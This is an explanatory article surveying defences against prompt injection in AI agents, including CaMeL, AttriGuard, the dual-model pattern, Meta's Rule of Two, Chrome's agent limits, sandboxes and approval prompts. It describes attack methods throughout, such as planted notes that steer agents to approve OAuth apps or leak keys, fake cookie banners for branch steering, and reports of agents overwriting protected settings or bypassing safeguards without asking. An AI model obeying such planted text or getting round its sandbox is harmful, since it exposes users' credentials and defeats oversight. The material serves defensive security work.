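If the probability falls from 90% to 80%, the control effect is about 0.1, and the request itself probably explains the call. If it falls from 90% to 1%, the effect is 4.5, and the text probably caused the call. Commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses one extra run to check whether the model still makes the call.

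MELON also runs the agent twice, but it replaces the user's request and checks whether the suspicious call still appears. AttriGuard keeps the request and weakens the text instead. Under AttriGuard, the agent still acts on the original document because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues had an agent act on the rewritten text alone, it completed 62% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71% under AttriGuard.

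Every step with a tool call needs a second run of the agent, at least one call to the auxiliary model for new text, and sometimes a call to the judging model. The average time per task rose from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. With Llama, the agent also used about twice as many tokens. That count excludes the auxiliary model, so total token use is higher.

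None of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard with any of the four models tested. He et al. then gave an adaptive attacker, who knew how the defence worked, 200 attempts at each of 61 cases.

| Defence | Adaptive success rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adaptive success rate, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 6.6% (4 cases) | 9.8% (6 cases) |
| PromptArmor, which asks a model to remove instructions | 30% | 41% |
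| PIGuard | 52% | 56% |
| MELON | 82% | Not tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Not tested | 25% |

Raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't help the attacker against AttriGuard on Gemini. But this attack, which He and colleagues adapted from the work of Nasr and colleagues, may have been weaker than the original. It succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 25% of cases, compared with 96% for the original, although the two teams used different samples of cases. AttriGuard is also He and colleagues' own defence, but they have released the code, so others can test it against stronger attacks.

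All the successful attacks aimed to get the agent to visit a certain website. A visit can look like a natural part of researching a question, so the attacker could drop the commanding language and just mention that the site had more information. The call then survived the rewrite. This weakness matters for integrations because Hossen's planted note worked by making an app approval look necessary for the user's task. A rewritten version would still state that an access review was holding up the export, and the agent might still approve the app. Nobody appears to have tested this.

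AttriGuard also doesn't cover tasks in which the user asks the agent to follow instructions in outside content, because He and colleagues don't define these as attacks. They expect it to have trouble with material that consists only of code, where facts and commands have the same form, and to raise more false alarms on long tasks. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama 3.3 70B completed roughly 20% fewer tasks under AttriGuard. The benchmark's agents call tools by name, so the results don't show how well AttriGuard would work for an agent that clicks on a screen.

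### When a lower success rate deters attackers

A defence that stops only some attacks can still be useful. OpenAI says its training loop makes Atlas harder to attack, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Whether the added difficulty matters depends on the attacker's situation.

Suppose it costs an attacker $F$ to develop a working text, and planting it is almost free. If $n$ agents read it, each falls for it with probability $p$, and each success is worth $V$, then the attack pays when

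$$n\,p\,V > F$$

A good defence lowers $p$ and raises $F$. Anthropic's improved safeguards, for example, cut the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, so an attacker would need nearly six times as many readers to get the same return. That would discourage an attacker targeting one company with one email, but it would matter much less to someone whose comment appears on a page that thousands of agents read, or who wants a key that can publish software to a project's users.

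Raising $F$ helps most when the attacker can't practise. Someone who plants text in Ines's document doesn't see her agent's response, and a clumsy attempt could alert her. But anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent and practise on their own account. In tests by He and colleagues, half of the successful attacks on PromptArmor worked within about 22 attempts on Gemini and 65 on Llama. A program can make that many attempts unattended.

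The developer can also shorten the time in which an attacker can recover $F$. If OpenAI discovers an attack and retrains the agent within days, the attacker has to find a new one. This works against attacks that spread widely enough for someone to notice, but less well against a text that an attacker uses once, on a valuable target. If that single attack adds an SSH key or an OAuth grant, retraining the model doesn't remove that access.

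OpenAI doesn't rely on resistance alone. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer trains them to spot dishonest customers but expects some to fool the worker, so its payment system also limits how much the worker can refund.

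## Keeping untrusted content away from the agent's decisions

The refund limit in OpenAI's comparison works even when a customer has completely fooled the worker, because it doesn't depend on the worker's judgement. Several agent designs work similarly. They assume that planted text will sometimes manipulate the model that reads it, so they don't let that model choose the agent's actions.

### Two models and a controller

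Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent's work between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and has access to tools. A quarantined model reads email, web pages and other outside text, and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them. The controller never shows the privileged model the outside text or anything the quarantined model wrote about it.

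If Ines asks for a summary of the supplier's document, the pattern works like this:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to open the document. The controller stores the text as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to Ines.

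The planted passage reaches only the quarantined model, which can't open the cloud console or register an SSH key. But that model can still produce a misleading summary, which might include an instruction for Ines to paste some text into a website. Willison listed this risk and called his own solution "pretty bad". The design makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text through to the privileged model removes the protection. His one exception was to let the quarantined model sort text into fixed categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them.

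### From two models to CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness with an example reproduced in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so text planted in them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

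Programmers call the order of the steps "control flow" and the movement of values between them "data flow". The two-model pattern protects only control flow, while DeepMind's system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), protects both. Willison's article and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which later extended the system, describe how CaMeL works.

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It sees only the request, so nothing in an email or document can influence the program.
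2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When a step needs information from outside text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Values derived from other values inherit their labels.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy is an ordinary function that somebody wrote in advance. The system can also ask the user, for instance when an email is going to an unfamiliar address.

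CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, like the references that Hardy proposed for the confused compiler. It enforces them in the software around the models.

### A key that may not leave the company

Suppose Ines asks her agent to send the supplier's support team the settings listed in the document. Without the planted passage, the document lists only the region where her servers run. The passage replaces the support team's address with the attacker's and adds an API key to the list. The region and the key are in the same settings file.

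The privileged model writes a plan with four steps: open the document, extract the address and the list of settings, look up those settings in the file, and email them. The quarantined model falls for the planted passage and returns the attacker's address and a list that includes the key. By the last step, the values have these labels:

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Supplier's document | Anyone |
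| List of requested settings | Supplier's document | Anyone |
| Settings to send, including the key | Settings file and supplier's document | Ines and her colleagues |

For a value $v$ derived from values $a$ and $b$, let $S$ be the set of sources and $R$ the set of permitted readers. A cautious rule for combining the labels is

$$S(v) = S(a) \cup S(b), \qquad R(v) = R(a) \cap R(b)$$

The settings to be sent therefore keep the narrower list of readers from the file. If the email policy requires the recipient to be a permitted reader of the contents, it blocks the message, because the attacker isn't one. The injection succeeded against the quarantined model, but the check didn't depend on that model's output being right. The label would also stay on the key if the model rewrote the key in another form, which is how a secret got past the text filter in OpenHands.

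The server region comes from the same file, so the policy would also block the legitimate email unless Ines approved it or someone had written a more detailed policy. If she approved the malicious version without noticing the key or the changed address, the key would go out.

Checking only the address an agent sends data to is not enough to prevent theft. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, had a coding agent upload a status report to an approved service while planted text told it to add a secret to the upload. With no network access, the agent leaked nothing but completed only 12 of 24 harmless runs in the larger of two tests. When software outside the sandbox delivered any request addressed to the approved service, both the honest uploads and the thefts succeeded. The researchers then blocked uploads that contained a complete line from the secret file, but two attacks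 got through by sending only the secret value. These were small tests with one local model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly points out that a sandbox that permits email can't stop an agent from emailing out sensitive data.

### The cost in completed tasks

According to Singh and Srinivasa, DeepMind reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Others who have run CaMeL since then found a much larger drop in task completion.

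*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL on all 97 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 tasks (30%). Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested CaMeL on the benchmark's 21 Slack tasks with four newer models. Depending on the model, it completed 4–6 tasks with its policies on and 13–17 with them off.

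Both papers propose rival systems, and fitting someone else's software to a new test can lower its score. But the comparison by Zhou and colleagues is useful because it separates the effect of the policies from the effect of splitting the agent into two models. On these tasks, most of the loss came from the policies.

Stricter policies can reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies in the same enforcement software, with GPT-4o as the agent. One policy came from FIDES, a system related to CaMeL, and the other was the paper's own. The agent completed 33% of ordinary tasks under the FIDES policy and 63% under the paper's policy, while attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under either. A low completion rate may therefore be due as much to the choice of policy as to labelling data itself.

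Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison is nervous about leaving this to users, since he finds access rules hard himself after two decades of involvement in application security. People get into the habit of clicking "yes" when a policy requires their approval too often.

Another drawback is wasted work, because CaMeL checks each action only when the agent is about to take it. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole plan before it runs. In one of their examples, a plan may not disconnect a computer from the network without approval from the incident team. If a plan breaks this rule, their software shows the privileged model where, and the model can try to repair the plan. A similar rule could require Ines's approval before any step that adds an integration. The method treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

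### What the policies add

All four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tests, with or without the policies, so the policies seemed to have only drawbacks there. However, a fixed set of attacks may be too easy a test, as with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

Zhou and colleagues tested their own system on the assumption that every injection would fool the model. Whenever a model read planted text, they replaced its whole prompt with that text, so that it followed the attacker's instructions directly. Up to 42% of the injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but none succeeded in 2,940 runs with them, after the researchers discounted 29 that the benchmark had scored wrongly. With policies, completed tasks fell from 494–558 of 735 to 294–351. This is the most direct evidence that such a defence can work even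 when the model is fooled, though the system tested is related to CaMeL rather than CaMeL itself, and its developers ran the test.

The separation fails when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in outside text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a rerun of CaMeL, without policies, on a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that would call whichever tool the file named, which gave control back to whoever had written the file. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in these reruns, but it again completed far fewer tasks.

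### Why a screen is harder

AgentDojo's agents call tools with clear names and inputs, such as one that sends a given text to a given address. A computer-use agent may output only a click at certain coordinates, which could log in, delete a file or approve an app, depending on what is on the screen.

This is a problem for both CaMeL's policies and its planning. A click has no recipient or message for a policy to check, and the privileged model has to write a plan without information on whether the browser is open, a cookie banner covers the page, or a button has moved. Computer-use agents normally handle such surprises by checking the screen before every action, but the screen may contain the attacker's text.

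In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan with a branch for each situation it predicts. At each branch, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined model compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter picks the matching branch. The planning model's instructions include routines that most tasks need, such as closing cookie banners.

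The resulting plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo, and about half of the steps are fallbacks that don't run. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, the agent completed 35 within three attempts, compared with 11 when its planning model had only generic instructions.

| Model operating the screen | Tasks | Completed on first attempt | Completed within several attempts |
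|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 60 | 42% | 65% (five attempts) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28% | 57% (five attempts) |
| UI-TARS | 339 | 15% | 23% (three attempts) |

The paper's headline claim is that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, given five attempts at each task and some way to pick out the successful one. Ines would normally get one attempt, for which the figure is 28%.

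The paper also claims a relative improvement of up to 19% for a small model, from 24.4% to 29.0% of tasks. This comparison counts 30 tasks that the benchmark marks as successful by default, and it allows the protected agent three attempts. With one attempt, the same calculation gives about 22%, slightly below the unprotected agent's 24.4%. The protected agent also had a much stronger model to write its plans.

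The design used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planning model again for every step, used almost 30 times as many. Foerster and colleagues have released their code. Two of the nine authors also worked on CaMeL, and three work for the company AI Sequrity.

### Attacks that follow the plan

Planted text can't add a step to such a plan, but it can influence which branch the agent takes or where it clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They left CaMeL's data-flow policies out of their test because those policies need tools with clear meanings.

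One attack put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already included a step for closing cookie banners, so the vision model found the fake one and the agent clicked it, which opened the attacker's website. Another attack altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model returned false but plausible information about what was on the screen.

One defence, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, exposed the fake banner in simple Google advertisements but not in a more flexible format. Another was to ask a second model to confirm what the first had seen. The second model couldn't reliably tell fake cookie banners from real ones without raising many false alarms, and the altered pixels fooled it even at its strictest setting.

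The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the user's task and could roughly predict the plan. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but a step for handling cookie banners is easy to predict because almost every browsing plan has one. A sequence such as a bank transfer is much harder to steer because the attacker has to falsify several answers in the right order.

An agent that reaches a malicious website can give the attacker a key or a connection only if its plan also contains a suitable later step. A plan to summarise a document probably wouldn't contain one. But a plan for the billing export in Hossen's test might include a fallback that approves any access request holding up the export, and a false description of the screen could trigger that fallback. A planned click can also land on the wrong button, since the interpreter clicks wherever the vision model directs it. Nobody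 appears to have tested branch steering against OAuth grants or API keys.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposed a simpler approach that doesn't require a new interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to let an agent have at most two of three properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

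If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. Ines's agent has all three, so she or its developer would have to restrict one.

| Properties the agent keeps | What Ines gives up | Effect on the planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Changes and outgoing messages without her approval | It can't add an app or send out a key unless she approves |
| A and C | The agent's access to her accounts and private files | It can misuse the agent but finds nothing of hers to steal |
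| B and C | Documents that outsiders can edit | It never reaches the agent |

If Ines only wants a summary, she loses almost nothing by limiting the agent to A and B, because the task doesn't require any changes. Limiting it to B and C works only if she can tell which documents are safe. Meta suggests accepting email only from trustworthy senders, but Ines has good reason to trust her supplier, and an intruder may still have added the passage. If she wanted the agent to read the document and then update her cloud machines to match, it would need all three properties, and she would have to supervise it.

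Property C covers new integrations as well as theft. But the rule applies to each session separately, and an injection can change settings that later sessions load. In the morning, an endpoint agent browsing without access to private data could add an attacker's tool server to its settings. That afternoon, it could open Ines's mail with the server running. To prevent this, developers would have to treat the agent's own settings as a sensitive system.

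Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and reports no tests. It also warns that a user may approve an action without checking it, and that approval is impractical for agents working in the background.

### Which sites Chrome's agent may use

Google has built some of these ideas into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes limits that extend the same-origin policy to the browser's Gemini agent. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of websites the agent may read and another of websites where it may also click and type. If a page contains a frame from a website on neither list, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model.

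When the agent tries to use a new website, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant to the user's task. This model isn't given web content, so planted text can't reach it directly. A similar model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and can reject it. Chrome also has fixed rules. Any web address the model writes must be a known public one, which makes it harder to hide a secret in the address. The agent has to ask the user before it visits certain sensitive sites or signs in with a saved password, and it is supposed to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

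If Ines asked Chrome's agent to summarise the supplier's document, the agent would need access to the website that hosts the document but not to her cloud console. A hijacked agent that tried to open the console would first have to get past the relevance check. To approve an OAuth grant, it would also need permission to click on the consent page. But a model makes the relevance check, and it judges a proposal that the hijacked agent wrote. If the task seems to require an outside service, as it did in SquareX's demonstrations, the model may well allow it.

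The limits also give little protection when the planted text and the target are on the same website, as in the GitLab tests by Evtimov and colleagues. Only the critic or a request for confirmation could stop such an attack.

Parker writes that the first version of Chrome's system tracked only the list of sites where the agent may act. A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome could read frames from other websites, which fits Parker's account. Google tests the defences with automated attacks and offers up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches, but Parker gives no success rates.

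### Has any widely used agent adopted CaMeL?

No widely used agent is publicly known to run CaMeL's full design. Chrome comes closest, and Parker says that CaMeL and the two-model pattern partly inspired its User Alignment Critic. But unlike CaMeL's planning model, the model that plans Chrome's actions reads web pages. Chrome uses its isolated model to review those actions.

The most explicit statement on adoption is in a sponsored article that SC Media published in August 2026. According to the article, no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. The same text was on Sophos's website by 12 May, so the claim was already a few months old. Sophos sells security products, and the article recommends other measures that companies can adopt sooner. It doesn't explain how the author checked the claim,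 and a company could use such a design without announcing it.

The research gives vendors reasons to hesitate. CaMeL's policies block many legitimate tasks, and the computer-use version completes far fewer tasks on the first attempt. Zhou and colleagues note that production systems commonly use sandboxes, which are coarser but don't require anyone to label data. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. In that mode, a classifier replaces most approval prompts, so whether an action is allowed depends, again, on a model's judgement.

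## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do, and recovering afterwards

An agent can't send out a key it can't read, even if the planted text is convincing and a classifier misjudges the action. Operating systems, account providers and company administrators can set limits that hold even when the model has been fooled. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett (2026) compares Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security company NCC Group and argues that such limits are necessary. In his limited tests, models often refused commands that looked like malware but carried out harmful ones that looked like part of building a product.

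Most of these limits block only one of the attacker's two aims. A list of permitted websites can stop a stolen key from leaving the machine, but it won't stop an agent from adding the attacker's SSH key to an account on a permitted site. A company rule against new apps blocks an OAuth grant, but it won't stop an agent from sending a password in an email.

### Giving the agent less to steal

Ines could give her agent its own account on the code host, with read access to the two repositories it works on. A hijacked agent could then leak those two, but it couldn't read the others or add an outsider to any of them. The code host would also record the agent's actions under the agent's name. The company would have to pay for and manage another account.

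In a browser, a separate profile signed in only to the sites a task needs gives much the same protection. Trail of Bits blames inadequate isolation for the flaws it found in agentic browsers, and a separate profile gives users some isolation without waiting for the vendor. It helps least with mail, because an assistant that answers Ines's mail needs access to her mailbox, including all the login codes and reset links in it.

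Where the agent does need a credential, the credential can have narrow permissions and expire quickly. A token that can only read one repository can't create a webhook. If someone steals a one-hour token at a random moment, it has half an hour left on average, whereas many API keys work until somebody revokes them.

Limiting a token's permissions protects more than shortening its life. A short life does little if the refresh token is in the same file as the access token, as it may be in the login files of Codex and Claude Code. Half an hour is also enough time for a program to use a powerful token to create another credential that doesn't expire, which a token with narrow permissions wouldn't allow.

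### A broker that holds the key

A broker is a program that holds an API key and uses it on the agent's behalf. If the agent requests this month's invoices, for example, the broker adds the key to the request and returns the invoices. The key never enters the model's context, so planted text can't make the model repeat it. A broker is simpler than CaMeL, which lets values pass through the agent and labels them.

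The broker has to run where the agent can't read its memory or files, and it has to check each request the agent makes. Without that check, the broker is another confused deputy, because a hijacked agent that can't read the key to Ines's cloud account could still use the broker to delete a machine or create a new key. Limiting the broker to a few kinds of request prevents this, but someone has to write those limits and update them when the work changes.

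Meta's assistant Muse runs in a separate cloud virtual machine for each user. It keeps login credentials away from the agent and monitors outgoing traffic. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that the research team NebuSec got past both protections, starting with a malicious web page. NebuSec could read and send out conversations and stored memories fairly early in the attack, but obtained the credentials only after using operating system flaws to take over the user's whole virtual machine.

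The researchers eventually got past the separation, but they needed a second, harder attack. Their access also stayed within one user's virtual machine. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published, and there is no evidence that anyone else used them.

### Sandboxes and their defaults

A sandbox can restrict which files a command reads, where it writes and which network addresses it contacts. All three coding agents that Plaskett examined offer a sandbox, but the default settings differed considerably in May 2026.

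| Product | Sandbox | What it did without asking | Trust in a new folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command line | Off by default; no native Windows version | Read files | Asked when it started |
| Cursor, desktop app | On by default on macOS | Wrote files and ran commands inside the project; contacted a preset list of sites | Didn't ask by default |
| Codex, command line | Available on macOS, Linux and Windows | Depended on an approval setting separate from the sandbox | Counted a folder as trusted once the user had worked there |

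(The last entry for Codex comes from Help Net Security's October report on the Downloads attack.)

By default, Claude Code relied on prompts to the user, while Cursor let the agent work freely inside a sandbox. Prompts might be safer for a careful user who reads each one, but a sandbox would be safer for a user who approves everything. These defaults also change quickly. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans, so anyone who relies on a sandbox should check that it is on.

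Plaskett prints the sandbox rules from a Claude Code session on a Mac. The rules let commands read any file the user could read, but write only in the project and a few other folders. They also limited network connections to two ports on the same machine, presumably belonging to a program that checks each destination. A hijacked agent could therefore have read an API key outside the project, and only the network check would have stopped it from sending the key out. Users can add rules that deny access to particular files, and Claude Code applies deny rules before allow rules.

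Restricting an agent to a list of approved sites doesn't stop an attacker who can use those sites too, and this weakness is hard to avoid. Cursor's preset list included GitHub and Google's cloud platform, where anyone can publish content, so an attacker could use them both to deliver instructions and to receive stolen data. Singh and Srinivasa's coding agent likewise leaked a secret through an approved service. Removing GitHub from the list would prevent attackers from using it this way, but a developer's agent needs GitHub. Permitting requests only to particular repositories makes more sense, if the software can enforce that.

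Sandboxes also tend to cover only part of the agent. In Claude Code, the sandbox applied to shell commands and the programs they started, while other tools relied on permission rules. Plaskett lists six sandbox escapes that vendors had fixed: three in Cursor, two in Claude Code and one in Codex. These counts may mainly reflect how closely people examined each product.

An agent on a desktop is harder to confine because it needs to see and click in the user's own programs. Running it in a virtual machine solves this only if those programs can also run there and the user doesn't sign in to every account there.

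### Keeping integrations out

The most useful protection for the settings on Ines's machine is to make them read-only for the agent. Plaskett found that all three coding agents tried to protect their configuration files. The Claude Code sandbox blocked writing to its settings, its add-on skills and several files that run when a command line opens. Cursor protected its tool-server list but exempted its folders of rules and skills, so an attacker might still have been able to inject lasting instructions there.

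The protection hasn't been reliable, and it fails if the agent switches off the sandbox. Plaskett lists five flaws in Cursor, since fixed, that let an agent overwrite a protected file. Five months after he wrote, Codex changed its machine-wide settings in Forever Security's test. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that agents in the Downloads tests had also bypassed their safeguards without asking permission.

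The most important rules are safer where the agent's user account can't write. On a company computer, an administrator can distribute Claude Code rules that deny an action before it reaches the automatic classifier, and users can't override these rules. Ines would then need the administrator's help to add a tool server, which is tedious for a developer who tries new tools every week but hardly noticeable for someone who adds two a year.

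The equivalent for online accounts is administrator approval of apps. Ines's agent could still click "Allow" on a consent page, but the click would send a request to an administrator instead of giving the app access. The administrator hasn't read the planted text and isn't treating the app as necessary to finish a task, as the agent is. They may still approve an app with a plausible name, particularly if they get many requests. People with personal accounts have no administrator, so they have to rely on the provider's warnings.

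Requiring a fresh login before adding a new key or grant works for both kinds of account. The login has to depend on something the agent can't supply, such as a touch on a hardware key, and happen at the moment of the change. If the provider accepts a login from ten minutes earlier, Ines may already have supplied the one the attacker needs.

None of this stops a hijacked agent from misusing an integration that the user approved for good reasons. If Ines has connected a chat service so that her agent can post build results, the agent can also post a key there.

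### Why people approve too much

Approval prompts are the most common control outside the model, and most of the others fall back on them for unusual cases. But they rely on people to review each request, and Plaskett writes that frequent prompts lead people to approve requests without reading them. According to Plaskett, vendors introduced sandboxes and automatic classifiers partly for this reason. The non-experts in the test by Zhang and colleagues also approved most of the requests they saw.

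Software also has to recognise which actions need a prompt. Claude Code, for example, runs commands without asking if they only read data. It is hard to tell which commands only read data, because the same program may be able to write data or run something else when given different options. Plaskett lists ten flaws, since fixed, that let an agent skip a prompt, nine of them in Claude Code. He also saw that Anthropic had carefully removed risky commands from its list of safe ones.

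Even when an approval prompt appears, it can mislead the user. One Claude Code feature runs scripts written by the model, but its prompt shows a short description, and the user has to open another view to see the script. When Plaskett examined the feature, it didn't run in the operating system's sandbox, so the prompt was the main protection. A user who approved it based on the description could have run code they had never seen.

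### Five built-in browsers

Another problem with the prompt that asks whether to trust a folder is that the user answers it before the agent has done anything. Forever Security's October 2026 study of browsers built into coding tools led to a dispute about how much that answer should cover.

These browsers let the agent preview a web app or read documentation. An ordinary browser stops a web page from running commands on the computer, stops a local file from reading other files, and controls what the address bar displays. Weizman tested whether the vendors had weakened these rules to make the browser more useful to the agent. According to Help Net Security, he found a broken rule in each of five products.

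| Product | What the flaw allowed | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could run a command after the user pressed one key | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A web page could display a false address | Fixed on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | A file in a project could read the rest of the disk | No longer open |
| Codex | A file in a project could read the rest of the disk | Open |
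| VS Code | A file in a project could read the rest of the disk | Open |

In the last three products, the attack worked only if the user opened a malicious project and, during setup, clicked the assistant's link to one of the project's files. The file then collected SSH keys, .env files and tokens from Forever Security's test machine and sent them out. The attack didn't require the model to read or send any secrets, so training it to resist injections would have made little difference.

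Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports, citing the folder-trust prompt, which Weizman says protects nobody. Anthropic turned down a report filed on 23 July but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. OpenAI hadn't answered a report from 27 July.

Plaskett says vendors usually treat it as a flaw if a project runs code before the user has trusted it, but hold the user responsible for harmful settings inside a trusted project. He also says vendors are responsible for protecting files outside the project. By that standard, Weizman has the better argument about the three file-reading flaws, because trusting one folder is no reason to expose the SSH keys in another. Anthropic's acceptance of the Noma report also supports Weizman's argument, assuming the report concerned the same flaw.

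KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) points out that the study also advertises Forever Security's products, but describes the technical details as well documented. The fixes to Cursor and Copilot support at least part of the study's findings. GitHub fixed its flaw before Forever Security had filed a report. The Cursor attack depended on the model and didn't work every time, and Help Net Security gives no success rates.

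### When a classifier answers the prompt

Vendors have tried to reduce prompt fatigue by letting a model answer most permission prompts. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, tested this approach in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's similar auto-review mode. A user asked each agent to review the security of an open-source library to which the researchers had added a malicious program. Text in the library's documentation made running the program look like a normal part of the review, and both agents ran it without asking the user.

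AI Now developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, the agent ran the program even after Sonnet 5 noticed that files didn't belong to the original library, or Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither found any.

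The researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate. They published a harmless version that others can run. AI Now contacted Anthropic and OpenAI, although the attack fell outside both companies' disclosure policies.

AI Now advises organisations with safety-critical operations that rely on open-source libraries or outside data not to let an agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It also discourages more restrictive modes in which developers approve each step, because developers may be tired or hurried, and it considers sandboxes insufficient because attackers have escaped from them before. Its own test didn't include a sandbox escape, since the attack ended once the program ran. In a virtual machine with no credentials and no network, the same attack would have gained the attacker very little. AI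 Now also argues against rushing such agents into the defence of critical infrastructure, where an escape could do far more harm than on Ines's laptop.

### Prompts for rare steps

People may approve too much because they are asked too often. If Ines gets 60 prompts a day and needs ten seconds to read each properly, that takes ten minutes a day, and nearly all of the requests will be harmless. If the agent asks only before it adds an integration, creates a credential or writes to a new address, she might see two prompts a week and spend 20 seconds on them. (These numbers are invented, but the difference between common and rare actions is real.)

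A rare prompt also stands out more. Ines has seen hundreds of requests to edit a file, but a request to connect a new app while the agent summarises a document should surprise her. To help her notice the problem, the prompt has to show the app and the permissions, or the address and the secret, along with the task the agent was doing. The software should take these details from the action itself, because a hijacked agent may describe it misleadingly. She also has to answer through a control that the agent can't click.

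Rare approval prompts won't catch every attack. Hossen's planted note presented an app approval as the step holding up a billing export, and a user who wanted the export might well agree. No published test appears to compare frequent prompts with rare ones for agents, so the case for rare prompts rests on what is known about prompt fatigue. Still, they interrupt users so little that they would be worth having even if they stopped only a minority of attacks.

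### Why detection is hard

Security software often judges a program by what started it. A command line opened by an unknown program is suspicious, but developers' agents routinely open command lines. Elastic, which sells security software, describes a case from July 2026 in which this routine use made even serious-looking activity hard to interpret.

On a developer's Mac, commands running under Claude Code logged in to a web address provided by a free tunnelling service, which makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. The commands downloaded spending figures, opened another tunnel, and installed start-up items to keep the tunnels running after a restart. The user had started some sessions with an option that skips permission checks. Alerts about tunnelling software had begun three days earlier.

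An attacker who wanted lasting access might do all of this, but so might a developer who asked an agent to set up access to an advertising dashboard from home. Elastic doesn't claim to know which happened. It recommends that analysts write down both explanations and not dismiss an alert just because a trusted agent started the activity. In another case, security software blocked a Cursor session that tried to extract tokens for tool servers and a project-tracking service from the Mac's password store.

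Agents sometimes have legitimate reasons to read credentials. Claude Code, for example, reads its own login token from the Mac's password store as part of its normal operation, so an alert for every such read would mostly produce false alarms.

### What the logs can still show

The agent's session transcript is often the best evidence, because it may contain both the planted text and the action that followed. A mail provider's log would show that Ines approved an app at 10:14, while the transcript could show that her agent had opened the supplier's document at 10:13 and that she had asked only for a summary. But transcripts are ordinary files, and an attacker who can run code may delete or change them. They may also contain secrets, so an investigator has to store copies carefully.

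The operating system can record which program changed a file, but often not which program read it. This matters for a stolen key because copying a key doesn't change the file. Kramer explains that the standard file-change records on macOS don't confirm a read, and that Windows records reads only after an administrator has turned on auditing for the relevant files. Linux can log reads too, but it produces so many entries that someone has to tune the settings. A company that hasn't set up read logging beforehand may never learn whether the agent opened a particular file.

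Records kept outside the machine are harder for an intruder to alter. Kramer mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic offer companies feeds of account and usage events. A code host or cloud provider may also list new keys, grants and project members. Google Cloud says it has extended its data-loss controls in Chrome Enterprise to agents' work, which could help a company notice sensitive data leaving through the browser. These controls may still miss a secret that has been altered, as the filter in OpenHands did.

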